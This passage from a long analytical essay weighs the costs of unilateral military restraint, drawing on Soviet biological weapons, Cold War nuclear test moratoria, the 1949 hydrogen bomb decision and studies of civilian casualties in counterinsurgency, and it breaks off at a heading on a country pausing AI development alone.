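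The scientists Zilinskas interviewed could only guess at Soviet war plans. Some imagined attacks on the survivors of a full nuclear exchange, which would have added to the catastrophe without changing who had won. The more worrying possibility is a European war with limited use of nuclear weapons, in which the Soviet Union might have used disease against the ports, airfields and supply depots that NATO needed to bring in reinforcements. Zilinskas judges that NATO countries were poorly prepared for such attacks.

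Vaccines, masks and a means of detecting an attack would have protected those ports, which an American stock of biological weapons would not have done, and Nixon's decision left the United States free to develop all three. The best argument for keeping the stock is that a president might hesitate to answer an outbreak of disease with nuclear weapons, so a threat to retaliate in kind would have been more believable. But the president would have had to be sure who had caused the outbreak before retaliating with any weapon, and the United States still had chemical weapons if it wanted a lesser response than a nuclear one.

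Later American decisions support this view. By 1980 most of the American agencies that had examined Sverdlovsk thought the Soviet Union was probably cheating, and relations between the two countries were bad. President Reagan's government spent more on defensive research but did not restart the offensive programme. President Bush's government did not restart it either after Pasechnik had described the full size of the Soviet programme, although by then the Cold War was ending. The United States thus seems to have lost very little by giving up the weapon. It lost more by being deceived, because it went without defences it might otherwise have built.

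The harm from a secret violation depends on how much damage the hidden weapon can do to an unprepared victim and how long the victim stays unprepared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of war is 1 per cent a year and the hidden weapon would do 15 more units of harm to an unprepared country than to a prepared one. If the country discovers the violation after two years, its expected loss is about 0.3. If discovery takes seventeen years, roughly the time from the Soviet expansion to Pasechnik's defection, the chance of war in that period is about 16 per cent and the expected loss is 2.4. The time needed to build defences after discovery adds to both figures. If the Soviet Union had resumed openly, as it did with nuclear tests in 1961, only the delay in building defences would have remained.

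The figure of 2.4 probably overstates the loss in the Soviet case relative to the two-year case, since the programme took years to build and was less dangerous at first. The weapon's power can matter much more than the delay in discovering it. If the hidden weapon could decide the whole war, and losing that war meant a loss of 500, one year of ignorance would carry an expected loss of 5, about twice the loss from seventeen years in the first example.

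## Rivals' responses and head starts: nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union did not match Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Unilateral restraint over nuclear weapons had more varied results. Nuclear tests are much harder to hide than germ laboratories, so historians can say fairly precisely which countries stopped testing, which followed and how long they took to do so.

Restraint puts a state at much less of a disadvantage if its rival also holds back. If the rival does not, the disadvantage depends on how far ahead the restrained state was and how long it would need to match the rival's new weapon. The 1949 American debate over the hydrogen bomb was largely about these two factors.

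### Osgood's graduated steps

In 1962 Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, published a plan for drawing a hostile rival into mutual restraint. He saw the arms race as a spiral of fear in which each side's threats provoked equally threatening replies, and he thought conciliatory moves might set off the same process in reverse. He called the plan graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

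The first mover announces a small conciliatory step, invites the rival to respond, and carries out the step without waiting for an answer. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*, each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the first mover, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival matches it, the next step can be larger. If the rival does nothing, the first mover keeps taking small steps for a while, because an enemy can easily dismiss a single gesture as a trick. Russia Matters, a website on American–Russian relations, adds that Osgood wanted a "measured response" to any hostile move, firm enough to show that the new policy was not weakness and mild enough to leave room for further progress.

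Osgood's own examples were modest. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit (1961)*, a news report on his ideas, mentions withdrawing from some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

Small steps limit what a rival can gain by exploiting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 50 units by unilaterally giving up a whole class of weapons. If it divides the cut into ten steps of 5 and stops after the rival has ignored two of them, it loses 10, and it can recover part of that by reversing the steps. It has also learned something about the rival. But steps that involve little sacrifice are less convincing, which is why Bidgood and Revill prefer steps that involve more.

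GRIT suits an assurance game or Plous's Perceptual Dilemma. A rival that would rather be the only one armed has no reason to answer.

### Four attempts, from 1958 to 1991

Four episodes of the Cold War test Osgood's claim that restraint invites restraint, although the governments involved were not all following his plan.

| First step | Rival's response | Time taken | Cost to the first mover |
|---|---|---|---|
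| Eisenhower's offer to pause testing, August 1958 | Moscow stopped after two last tests, then resumed in September 1961 | About ten weeks | A slow return to testing in the atmosphere |
| Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, June 1963 | Moscow agreed to a partial test ban | About six weeks | Very little, because underground tests continued |
| Gorbachev's halt to all tests, August 1985 | Washington kept testing | No matching halt in nearly 19 months | Delay to Soviet weapons work |
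| Bush's cuts to short-range weapons, September 1991 | Moscow announced similar cuts | About a week | Little at the time, but Russia kept a larger stock |

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain were about to begin their own series and went ahead. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva, provided that the Soviet Union did too. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, carried out two more tests in the first days of November, and then did not test again for almost three years.

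Neither side had made a binding promise. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States was free to test again but would give notice first. According to the National Security Archive, advocates of low-yield battlefield weapons pressed both Eisenhower and Kennedy to end the pause. James Goodby, a former American diplomat, recounts that Kennedy decided by April 1961 to keep seeking a complete test ban instead.

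The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so on 1 September. In about two months it set off more than fifty devices, including one of about 50 megatons (equivalent to 50 million tons of TNT), the largest man-made explosion ever. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have started preparing during the pause. The United States held an underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. Its readiness had declined during the pause, but there is little sign that this did it lasting military harm, since it had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union and saw no need for a 50-megaton bomb of its own.

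Supporters of GRIT cite Kennedy's initiative more than any other example. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on his speech of 10 June 1963 records that he called on Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. He also said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, so this restraint was conditional. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a ban on all tests except those underground, and the negotiators finished the treaty on 25 July.

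The speech may deserve less credit than this sequence suggests. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, both had completed large series of atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, and they had arranged the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. The treaty also required little sacrifice. The United States carried out about two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing it, and a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books called it the outstanding example of disarmament talks as "a theater of delusion". By the autumn of 1963 the exchange of gestures was slowing, partly because West Germany and other allies had become uneasy.

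Gorbachev's 1985 halt was more demanding because it also covered underground tests and he kept it up though the United States did not reciprocate. He extended it several times, but the United States wanted to go on testing and easily ignored the halt for a year and a half, carrying out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The halt did bring some benefit, because in 1986 Moscow let a private group of American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site, which helped to show that outsiders could verify a ban.

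Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and stop keeping its bombers on alert. Gorbachev responded with measures covering nuclear artillery, mines, short-range missiles and weapons at sea. He also announced a new one-year halt to Soviet tests. The United States had not matched a Soviet halt in 1985, when it still wanted to test new designs. With the Cold War over, Congress voted for a matching halt within a year, and the United States stopped testing in the autumn of 1992.

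Neither Washington nor Moscow could inspect the other's 1991 cuts. Washington later complained that Russia had not carried out all of its cuts. By recent estimates, Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 short-range nuclear weapons and the United States has about 200. That imbalance may matter in a European war, but the United States probably would not have kept its nuclear artillery shells anyway.

In these cases the rival reciprocated quickly if it already had its own reasons to stop, and otherwise did not reciprocate. None of the four first steps clearly changed the mind of a government that wanted a weapon. In 1963 and 1991, the first step may still have made a difference by showing the other government that it could safely stop. In 1991 it may also have avoided years of negotiation when the Soviet Union had only months left.

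### Whether Moscow built regardless

Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defence, told Congress in 1979 that Soviet military spending had not responded to American restraint, and that the Soviet Union kept building whether the United States built or cut. He had some evidence for this. The United States stopped adding long-range land-based missiles in 1967, when it had 1,054. The Soviet Union passed that number within a few years and had about 1,600 by the mid-1970s.

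Moscow probably had little American restraint to respond to. During the 1970s the United States put multiple warheads on many of its missiles and roughly doubled its strategic warheads. A Soviet planner who counted warheads instead of missiles would have seen an American build-up. The decade therefore shows only that Moscow did not respond to a limit on one kind of hardware, which is a narrower finding than Brown's.

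If Brown was right, American building did not provoke Soviet building either. The rival's response then doesn't make restraint better or worse, and the only disadvantages of restraint are losing the military value the weapon would add and risking that the rival gets it first. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 argued partly on those terms.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The physicist Edward Teller, Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission and several allies wanted to respond with a crash programme for the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, though nobody yet knew how to make one work. Existing atomic bombs released energy by splitting heavy atoms, a process called fission. The Super would use a fission explosion to set off the fusion of hydrogen isotopes. In theory, designers could make it as powerful as they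 liked by adding fuel.

The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), nine scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of them met at the end of October and judged that an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and to devastate an area 20 to 100 times as large. The area a blast destroys grows with about the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy gives a hundredfold increase in area.

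All eight opposed an all-out effort but disagreed about the terms. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, said that the United States should never build the Super. They called it a potential "weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building the Super, and that if the Russians used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" in reply.

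Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to link American restraint to a worldwide pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test without inspectors, and could retaliate with atomic bombs if a rival produced or used a Super. Their proposal was closer to conditional restraint than the majority's, which was unilateral.

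Both groups wanted America to stay heavily armed. The committee recommended expanding the production of fission bombs, developing more of them for the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient. These were substitutes for the Super, and work on boosting would also have maintained American knowledge of fusion.

Three of the five atomic energy commissioners sided with the advisers, but Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see why American restraint should lead to Soviet restraint. McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for hoping it would. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate,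 unhappily agreed. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a specialist blog, quotes him as saying, "I do not think we should intentionally lose the armaments race."

On 31 January 1950 Truman met Secretary of State Dean Acheson, the secretary of defence and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They told him the Russians could, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice but to go ahead with it.

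Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between his two options but should have had a third. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests alone, while continuing theoretical work and relying on the equipment that had detected the Soviet atomic test to detect violations. Nobody could be sure of having the weapon without testing it, so such a ban would have stopped the race at its most visible stage. Fermi and Rabi had come close to this idea, but nobody asked them to develop it. Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have accepted the ban.

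### York's alternative histories

Strauss believed that if the United States had waited for a successful Soviet test before starting, it might never have had time to catch up. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York checked this claim, starting from the actual dates. York was well informed but not neutral. He had been the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which worked on the hydrogen bomb, and by the 1970s he advocated ending nuclear tests.

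| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 1950 | Truman orders work on the bomb | Government orders work on the bomb |
| March 1951 | Teller and Stanislaw Ulam find a workable design | |
| November 1952 | "Mike", 10 megatons, too heavy to use as a weapon; "King", a fission bomb of half a megaton | |
| August 1953 | | "Layer cake", 0.4 megatons, partly fusion, deliverable by aircraft |
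| March 1954 | "Bravo", 15 megatons, in a form suited to aircraft | |
| March–April 1954 | | Scientists find a design like Teller and Ulam's |
| November 1955 | | First bomb of that design, 1.6 megatons, dropped from an aircraft |

Teller and Ulam's design has two stages. A fission bomb at one end of a heavy case gives off radiation, which compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel until it ignites. The Soviet layer cake of 1953 had only one stage, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel inside a shell of ordinary explosive. It was powerful, but its designers could not enlarge it cheaply, so York did not count it as a "superbomb".

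In York's alternative histories, Truman follows his advisers and does not order a superbomb, and the Soviet Union ignores American restraint. The United States keeps improving its fission bombs and tests one of them, King, by November 1952. It begins a crash programme to build a superbomb only after its instruments detect the Soviet layer cake test in August 1953. The real programme took just under three years from Truman's order to the Mike test. York expected a later one to take as long or a little less, because it would have had better computers, results from boosted bombs and wider political support. He estimated that the United States would have had its first superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

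| History | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | American lead of three years |
| York's "most probable" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | American lead of roughly one to three years |
| York's "worst plausible" alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | From two months ahead to five months behind |

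The two alternatives differ only in the date of the Soviet test. York thought that the Mike test had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and that without that test they would probably have needed some years longer. Even in his worst case, the United States would have been at most a few months behind. This would have mattered little, because a country usually needs several years to get from a first test to a large number of weapons.

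### Whether Stalin would have held back

York assumed that Moscow would ignore American restraint. The majority of the advisory committee had hoped it would not, and Russian archives opened in the 1990s offer some evidence for both views. *The Race Accelerates*, a 1996 history by Goncharov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, describes a slow beginning. In 1948, after the spy Klaus Fuchs had delivered American documents, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. By mid-1949 they had recommended a larger programme, but the leadership put off a decision. Four days after Truman's announcement, the committee in charge of the atomic project discussed the hydrogen bomb, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered scientists to build it.

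This changed the historian David Holloway's earlier account. His 1979 research note, *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, published declassified American data on Soviet tests that supported York's view that the layer cake was not a superbomb. Holloway also pointed out there that Soviet writers did not mention Truman's decision as a stimulus. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), he concluded from Goncharov's work that Truman's decision and the Mike and Bravo tests had all made the Soviet effort more urgent. Brown's account of a rival that built regardless therefore fits the existence of the Soviet programme better than its pace.

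American restraint might have slowed the Soviet nuclear programme, but it probably would not have stopped it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway said that Stalin made the atomic bomb the Soviet Union's first priority in 1945, when the war had left much of the country in ruins, and that more than 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951. Stalin thought that any sign of weakness would encourage the Americans to keep intimidating him. According to a review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* on the website Amok Dispatch, Holloway doubts that Stalin, given how suspicious he was, would have responded to American restraint with his own.

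Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind the layer cake and later a dissident, went further in his memoirs. He wrote that Stalin and his police chief Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear project, already understood what the bomb could do and would not have given it up. He believed they would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness and exploited it as soon as they could. Sakharov was a junior scientist in 1950 and knew the leadership's thinking only indirectly, but his judgement fits what Holloway found about Stalin.

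Soviet scientists had a different motive. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books, quotes Sakharov as writing in 1988 that he and his colleagues had thought their work "absolutely necessary as a means of achieving a balance in the world". An American halt would have weakened that motive. This might have made some scientists less eager, but it probably would not have stopped the programme under Stalin.

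Sakharov's argument is a serious objection to the majority's hope of leading by example. It is a much weaker objection to York's calculation, which already allows for the Soviet Union pressing on alone. It would threaten that calculation only if the Soviet Union could have exploited American restraint by building the bomb sooner, and Soviet scientists could not have gone much faster. The February 1950 order called for a test of the layer cake in June 1952, and they missed that date by fourteen months even though the work had the highest priority.

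### How well York's dates hold up

The Soviet delay in York's most probable history is the weaker of his two estimates, though Goncharov partly supports it. Soviet scientists found the two-stage design within weeks of Bravo, because reports of that explosion convinced them that a good design existed and that it was not one they had been trying. They do not seem to have copied the American design. Holloway finds that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the Mike test, although Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews had argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1990 that its fallout could have revealed the principle of strong compression.

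However, the Soviet team was already close before Bravo. At the end of 1953 they gave up a design they had spent years on, a tube of fuel that would not burn. On 14 January 1954 Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zel'dovich sketched a bomb in which one atomic explosion would compress a separate fusion charge. They still expected hot gas to compress it, and had not seen that radiation could do this better. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, point out that the charge in the sketch looks like the layer cake without its ordinary explosives. Without Bravo, the team might have needed another year or several, and nobody can say which.

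The Soviet Union also had a way to build a megaton bomb without the two-stage design. Wellerstein and Geist describe an enlarged layer cake, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, that was ready for testing by August 1955. Soviet designers shelved it because the two-stage bomb needed only about a quarter as much nuclear material. If they had never found the two-stage design, they could have tested the large layer cake that autumn, though they would not have had enough material to build many. York wrote before these facts were public, and they make his worst plausible history look at least as likely as the one he thought most probable.

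York may also have overestimated how quickly the United States would have developed the H-bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, notes that Teller and Ulam found their idea during calculations for a fusion experiment that the laboratories had planned in response to the first Soviet bomb. In York's alternative histories, that experiment does not take place in 1951.

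The United States and the Soviet Union each took about 20 months to test the two-stage idea once they had it. Finding it took the Americans 14 months from Truman's order and the Soviet scientists about four years from theirs. If an American programme starting in August 1953 had also needed four years to find the idea, its first test would have come in roughly the spring of 1959, more than three years after the Soviet one.

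A gap that long is unlikely, because the follower can learn from the leader. Hirsch and Mathews found that the Americans gave British scientists debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and that the British learned the key to the design from it. If American scientists had done the same within a few months, they could have tested a bomb around the end of 1957, about two years after the Soviet Union. But a follower cannot count on this, since the Soviets failed to learn from the American Mike test. Two years is therefore a reasonable pessimistic estimate, though the gap could have been longer.

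### What a Soviet lead would have meant

By Wellerstein's figures, the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union had 200. American bombers could reach Soviet cities from nearby bases, while Soviet bombers had much farther to fly. King, which Hans Bethe had proposed as a substitute for the Super, gave the United States a half-megaton fission bomb. By the two-thirds rule, the Soviet bomb of November 1955 would have destroyed only about twice the area that King could.

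Larger bombs were worth more to the Soviet Union than to the United States, because the Soviet Union had few bombs and could expect few of its bombers to get through. A Soviet lead would have increased the damage that America might suffer in a war, but it would not have protected Soviet cities from thousands of American fission bombs. Wellerstein doubts that American leaders would ever have lost confidence in that deterrent.

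The political risk is harder to dismiss. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks that any president who had refused to build the bomb would have suffered the heaviest political damage after an apparent Soviet breakthrough. A comparison of blast areas might not have reassured voters and allies frightened by an explosion in Kazakhstan. They might also have pushed the government into a larger and more reckless build-up than the one it had declined in 1950.

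York's result therefore depends more on the fission stockpile than on the timetable. In the pessimistic case, the United States loses its entire lead in hydrogen bombs but is still safe from a Soviet ultimatum because it can already destroy the Soviet Union with fission bombs. If it had also held back on fission bombs, which the advisory committee never suggested, the same two-year gap could have been very dangerous.

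## Limits on firepower and the reaction of civilians: Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

In the nuclear cases, the strategic cost of restraint depended on what a rival government did next. In a war against insurgents, it also depends on local civilians, who can help either side. An army that limits its air strikes and shelling keeps its weapons but often restricts their use more than the law requires. This restraint is usually unilateral, since insurgents seldom promise anything in return. Its effects are easier to study than those of renouncing a weapon, because armies log thousands of strikes and attacks with dates and map coordinates, so researchers can compare villages within the same war.

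### How civilians can punish an army

Insurgents avoid pitched battles and depend on civilians for food, shelter and recruits. The army also depends on civilians, mainly to learn who the insurgents are and where they have hidden their bombs. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) distinguishes selective violence, which picks out individual suspects, from indiscriminate violence, which strikes whole places or groups. If an army kills only people who help the insurgents, a villager can stay fairly safe by not helping. Bombing the whole village removes most of that protection, so joining the insurgents may even be safer than staying neutral, and some survivors will also want revenge.

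Villagers might instead blame the insurgents for drawing fire and press them to leave. To become safer this way, though, the village has to act together against armed men who may be living in it. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, adds that heavy shelling can empty the countryside, depriving insurgents of taxes and supplies. He cites an insurgent in South Vietnam who recalled the safe areas shrinking "like a piece of meat drying in the sun" as frightened people moved to government camps.

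### Bombing and control in South Vietnam

Most of the bombs the United States dropped in Indochina fell on South Vietnam, the country it was defending. Kocher and his colleagues combined pilots' reports of these raids with American district advisers' ratings of how far the government or the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, controlled each hamlet. Their data cover more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. Of the hamlets the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully under its control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed that month.

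That gap might reflect the choice of targets, since aircraft struck hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as those under full government control. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar terrain, population, wealth and earlier control. In the matched data, bombing lowered a contested hamlet's chance of coming under moderate government control by 9.5 percentage points and raised its chance of coming under moderate Viet Cong control by 7.8 points. The government was gaining ground overall in late 1969, so bombing seems to have slowed its progress.

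Their other method is less convincing. They used the July and August ratings to predict which hamlets the Americans would bomb in September, then related the predicted bombing to control in December. The estimated effect has the same direction but is implausibly large. Each extra raid moves a hamlet about 1.4 points towards the Viet Cong on a five-point scale, whereas in their simpler model even ten raids change the probability of any outcome by at most 13 percentage points. The method assumes that, once September's rating is taken into account, the earlier ratings are related to control in December only through bombing. If a single month's rating is a rough measure, the earlier ones contain extra information about how strong the Viet Cong was, and the method wrongly attributes the effect of that strength to the bombing.

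Dell and Querubin used a natural experiment to study the effects of bombing in Vietnam. The American military gave each hamlet a security score, and an algorithm that helped to target air strikes rounded the scores. Two almost identical hamlets could receive different amounts of bombing because their scores fell on opposite sides of a rounding threshold. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Dell and Querubin also compared neighbouring military regions, one where American forces relied on overwhelming firepower and one where they put more effort into winning people over. Firepower plausibly led to more attacks and worse attitudes towards the United States, though the regions may have differed in other ways.

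### Civilian deaths and later attacks in Afghanistan and Iraq

The best-known estimate for Afghanistan comes from Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*. They compared districts with similar past trends in violence but different numbers of civilians killed by the NATO-led coalition. Each civilian death was associated with about 0.03 extra insurgent attacks per 1,000 inhabitants over the next six weeks, or five or six extra attacks after an incident that killed two civilians in an average district of 83,000 people. Because the attacks did not increase at once, the researchers attributed the rise more to revenge and recruitment than to a sudden loss of information.

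They relied on the coalition's own casualty records, which may be incomplete. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, they found that air strikes caused only about 6 per cent of the civilian casualties the coalition inflicted. The United Nations mission in Kabul blamed air strikes for 359 of the 596 civilian deaths that Afghan and international forces caused in 2009. The UN counted only deaths and included those caused by Afghan forces, but these differences hardly explain so wide a gap.

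The same researchers found no similar reaction in Iraq. Two of them, Condra and Shapiro, later did find one, using Iraqi data from 2004 to 2009. *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties* (Shapiro, 2014) summarizes their finding that attacks rose after the coalition killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them. However, attacks did not fall after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni areas, where insurgents were most popular, or rise after the coalition killed civilians in areas of mixed sect. The two analyses conflict about Iraq as a whole, so the Iraqi result is less certain than the Afghan one.

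There is more direct evidence that civilians reward and punish armed groups by giving or withholding information. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro 2016) used declassified counts of tips to coalition forces in Iraq and found that tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, likewise found that people harmed by insurgents in Afghanistan gave the security forces more intelligence. An army can therefore gain from protecting civilians even if its enemy does not, and it may gain more in that case because civilians have a clearer reason to prefer it.

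Lyall's later study, *Bombing to Lose?*, complicates this account. He examined nearly 23,000 air strikes and "shows of force", in which aircraft fly low without attacking, in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2011. Insurgent attacks increased around bombed places for at least 90 days, compared with attacks around similar places that had not been bombed. But civilian deaths explained little of the increase. Lyall thinks that insurgents stepped up their attacks to show that they could still fight. If so, more accurate bombing would save civilians but prevent few later attacks, and forces would have to carry out fewer strikes to prevent more of them.

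### Chechnya, where shelling reduced attacks

Lyall's earlier work on Chechnya suggests the opposite. Russian forces fought a guerrilla war there from the spring of 2000, and Lyall recorded 159 artillery strikes on or near populated places up to the end of 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368.

Lyall argues that chance largely determined which villages were shelled. The base at Shali accounted for 71 per cent of the shelling and fired at irregular times to disturb insurgents' movements, without waiting for signs of the enemy. The rest came from the base at Khankala, mainly because soldiers were drunk or made mistakes. Lyall compared 73 shelled places with 74 that were within artillery range but not hit, matching them on features such as population, poverty, altitude and earlier fighting. He counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike.

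Attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not lead to more attacks, contrary to what a theory based on revenge would predict.

Duck of Minerva's *The Logic of Violence in Counterinsurgency* (2009), a blog post on the study, questions whether such a firing pattern is random. Gunners who avoid a fixed schedule may still favour some areas. Matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it if the gunners knew things Lyall could not measure. Insurgents may also have waited more than 90 days or taken revenge elsewhere, although Lyall points out that Chechen custom calls for quick revenge.

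The studies also differ in what they measured.

| Study | Force used | How the researchers allowed for the choice of targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocher and colleagues, Vietnam | Air strikes | Matching, and earlier control as a predictor of bombing | Viet Cong control rose |
| Dell and Querubin, Vietnam | Air strikes | Rounding thresholds in the targeting algorithm | Insurgent activity rose |
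| Condra and three colleagues, Afghanistan | Any force that harmed civilians | Districts with similar past violence | Attacks rose |
| Lyall, Afghanistan | Air strikes | Similar places without bombing | Attacks rose |
| Lyall, Chechnya | Artillery | Near-random fire, and matching | Attacks fell |

Attacks in a village can fall either because insurgents have lost it or because they control it completely and have nobody left to fight. Kocher and his colleagues therefore prefer to measure control. This difference in measures may explain part of their disagreement with Lyall over Chechnya, but it can't explain why Lyall found opposite effects on attacks in Chechnya and Afghanistan.

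The insurgencies also differed, and violence that crushes a small, isolated movement may only provoke one that can retreat and recruit elsewhere. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and strong outside support, so a frightened village could do little to change its tactics. Chechen insurgents fought in groups of ten to twenty-five, mostly under local commanders whom their neighbours might influence. Russia also had nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, an area the size of New Jersey. The coalition in Afghanistan always had fewer than twice as many foreign troops, in a country about thirty times as large.

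Even if the Chechen result is right, it covers only the number of attacks. The war killed an estimated 15,000 to 25,000 civilians, and a government that depended on allies or a critical press might have had to stop fighting before such methods worked.

### The 2009 rules in Afghanistan

The American counterinsurgency manual of 2006, which General David Petraeus had helped to produce, warned that air strikes could turn people against the government and hand insurgents a propaganda victory. After American bombs killed dozens of civilians in Farah province in May 2009, the coalition's new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, tightened its rules in a July directive, telling commanders to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. He warned against "winning tactical victories – but suffering strategic defeats" by alienating the population. He acknowledged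 that holding fire put troops at risk, but argued that alienating the population would put them at greater risk. Troops could still call for air support in self-defence if they had no other option.

Many soldiers complained that the rules, or their superiors' interpretation of them, left troops without help under fire. The battle of Ganjgal on 8 September 2009 became the best-known example. Insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers near a village, and officers at a distant command post turned down repeated requests for artillery. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds. Army investigators mainly blamed negligent leadership at the command post. The rules allowed fire in self-defence, but an officer who expects blame for dead civilians may refuse a request that the rules permit.

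Soldiers and commanders could both have been right. Suppose, for illustration, that one insurgent attack in forty kills a coalition soldier. If holding fire spares two civilians and thereby prevents six later attacks, as the Afghan estimate suggests, it saves 0.15 soldiers' lives on average. Restraint then reduces coalition deaths overall if it raises the chance that a soldier dies in the current fight by less than 15 percentage points. A patrol pinned down by machine guns may face a larger added risk, and the benefit goes mostly to other soldiers on later days. If Lyall is right that insurgents respond to the strike itself and not to civilian deaths, restraint would also save soldiers' lives when a strike endangers no civilians.

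The rules probably reduced the harm to civilians. The UN mission attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, even though the fighting was spreading. Some of this decline began before the rules, because McChrystal's predecessor had also cut back air strikes.

Coalition deaths rose over the same period, from 295 in 2008 to 521 in 2009 and 711 in 2010, according to the website iCasualties. The rules cannot explain most of that increase. The force more than doubled between early 2009 and late 2010 and moved into Taliban strongholds, and roadside bombs caused more than half of its combat deaths. Villagers' tips can protect soldiers from buried bombs, which air strikes rarely do. A later American military review found no sign that protecting civilians had increased the coalition's casualties. These figures are too crude to rule out a modest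 increase, or to show whether the rules led to soldiers' deaths in particular fights.

Petraeus took over in the summer of 2010. He kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but forbade subordinates to add restrictions without his approval, which suggests he took the complaints seriously. World Politics Review observed that air strikes then expanded dramatically under the general most closely associated with the manual's warning. Civilian deaths from coalition and Afghan fire nonetheless continued to fall in 2010 as a whole, so the toll did not depend only on the number of strikes. Crews could also reduce it by taking more care over where and when they dropped their bombs.

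Restraint also brought political benefits that local counts of attacks leave out. President Hamid Karzai repeatedly condemned coalition air strikes, and foreign troops needed his government's cooperation. In September 2009, two months after the new directive, a German colonel near Kunduz called in an American strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The strike killed about a hundred people, many of them civilians. It forced a German minister and the head of the German armed forces out of their posts, and made an already unpopular war harder to defend. Lieutenant General David Deptula, a senior American air force officer, still doubted that far fewer civilian casualties would bring "game changing results on the political battlefield". Restraint did not prevent the Taliban from returning to power in 2021, though looser rules might not have done so either.

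### Wars between states

These findings may not apply to a war between two regular armies. Such armies usually wear uniforms, hold recognisable lines and conscript their soldiers, so they depend less on the goodwill of nearby villagers. Civilians behind the enemy's lines also have fewer chances to pass on information. Protecting them may therefore bring much less military benefit.

Holding fire can also be far more dangerous against a conventional army than against insurgents. An insurgent band that escapes an air strike may later kill a few soldiers, while an armoured brigade may break through the front. Troops in Afghanistan could often wait, withdraw or surround a house, because losing one fight would not lose the war. An army defending its own capital has fewer alternatives to firepower and less time to benefit from civilians' gratitude.

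## What a country would lose by pausing AI alone

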